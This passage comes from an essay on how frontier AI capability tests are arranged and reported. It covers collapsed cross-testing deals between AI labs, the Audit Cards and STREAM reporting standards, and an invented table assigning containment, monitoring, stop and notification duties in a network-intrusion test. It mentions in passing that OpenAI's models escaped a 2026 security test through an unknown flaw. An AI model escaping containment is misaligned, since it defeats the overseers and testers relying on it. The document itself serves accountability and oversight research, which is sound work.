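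The arrangement for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models was hard to sustain. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes (iAfrica, *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*). In 2026 the companies nearly reached a new agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. It would have covered only commercially available models and barred each company from keeping the other's data (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). Rai described the talks as continuing, but two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contract stage.

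A company can test a rival's public models without such a deal. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran its simulations on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as well as its own. A deal is mainly useful for getting filters relaxed, or for testing a model before release, which the proposed deal wouldn't have allowed.

### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting format that would make it easier for outsiders to judge a test. Every evaluation report would explain who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

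They checked 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 against this list. Only three gave any details about conflicts of interest, contracts or how the company had selected evaluators, and those details mostly concerned the people who supplied human scores for comparison. Seven described the evaluators' access or resources. None stated what change to the model would make the report's findings out of date.

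*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. Under these criteria, a company should report its elicitation methods, the number of runs, and which results would have proved its conclusion wrong. It should also state whether it registered those results in advance.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met, even partially. None included sample questions, a full account of elicitation or a statement of which specific results would have overturned its conclusions. The reports were among the most detailed available, but the companies wrote them before STREAM existed.

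Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM, so they were running a test of their own design. As precautions, two of them scored most of the evaluations independently, all three discussed the disagreements, and they sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

A company could meet every STREAM criterion with a detailed report on a useless benchmark. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that writing detailed reports could also take time away from the evaluation itself, especially at small organisations. Leaks are easier to limit. Reed and colleagues think readers could learn a lot from one sample question, with dangerous details removed, while most of the test stayed secret. STREAM's designers suggest that an independent body, such as a government institute, examine any details too sensitive to publish and add a statement to the report.

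### A statement of roles

Neither format has a heading for keeping the model contained or for warning the people it might harm. The 2026 security tests showed that a statement of roles needs both headings. In the invented example below, Company A trained Model M, Tester B designed and ran the test, and Reviewer C works for neither. The test measures whether Model M can break into a simulated company network.

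| Step | Who was responsible | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and threshold | A and B | They agreed before the run that solving 25% of 80 tasks would trigger stronger safeguards |
| Tasks and scoring rule | B | C tried 20 tasks, and B repaired three before the run |
| Harness and elicitation | B | B tuned the harness on 15 practice tasks and adopted one setting that A suggested |
| Containment | B | B built the network. The day before the run, A confirmed that the model couldn't reach the internet. The prompt listed the permitted systems and put everything else off limits |
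| Running | B | One attempt at each task, with no unpublished runs |
| Monitoring | B | A named engineer watched each shift. A and B could each stop the run without the other's consent |
| Exclusions | B, with C's approval | None. A server failed during two tasks, which count as failures. Without them the score is 21.8% |
| Scoring | B | 17 of 80 tasks solved, or 21.3%. C rescored 16 transcripts without seeing B's scores and agreed on all of them |
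| Notification | B to tell A within an hour, A to tell any victim within 24 hours | No incident |
| Interpretation | B | The score is too close to 25% to rule out the ability |
| Decision | A | A added the safeguards |
| Payment and publication | A paid B a fixed fee in advance | A removed two passages for security reasons, and B says they don't affect the conclusion |
| Not checked | | Nobody repeated the run, and C saw no tasks beyond its sample of 20 |

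B should fill in the statement's names and rules before the test starts, while the companies can still assign any job nobody has taken. Anthropic and Irregular would then have had to decide who was checking the network and who was watching the logs. The statement wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping through an unknown flaw, but its monitoring and notification rows would have shown who had to respond.

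B still does most of the work, including interpreting the results of its own test. An outsider can see from the statement where that matters. If the model later turns out to be more dangerous than its score of 21.3% suggested, an investigator can ask B about the harness, A about the setting it suggested, and C about the tasks it reviewed.

The entries could also be false. B could claim to have no unpublished runs when it had five, though A's usage records might expose that. Naming B also doesn't make it accountable in Bovens's sense. For that, A and B would have to give the statement to someone, such as a regulator, who can demand the logs and penalise them for a false entry.
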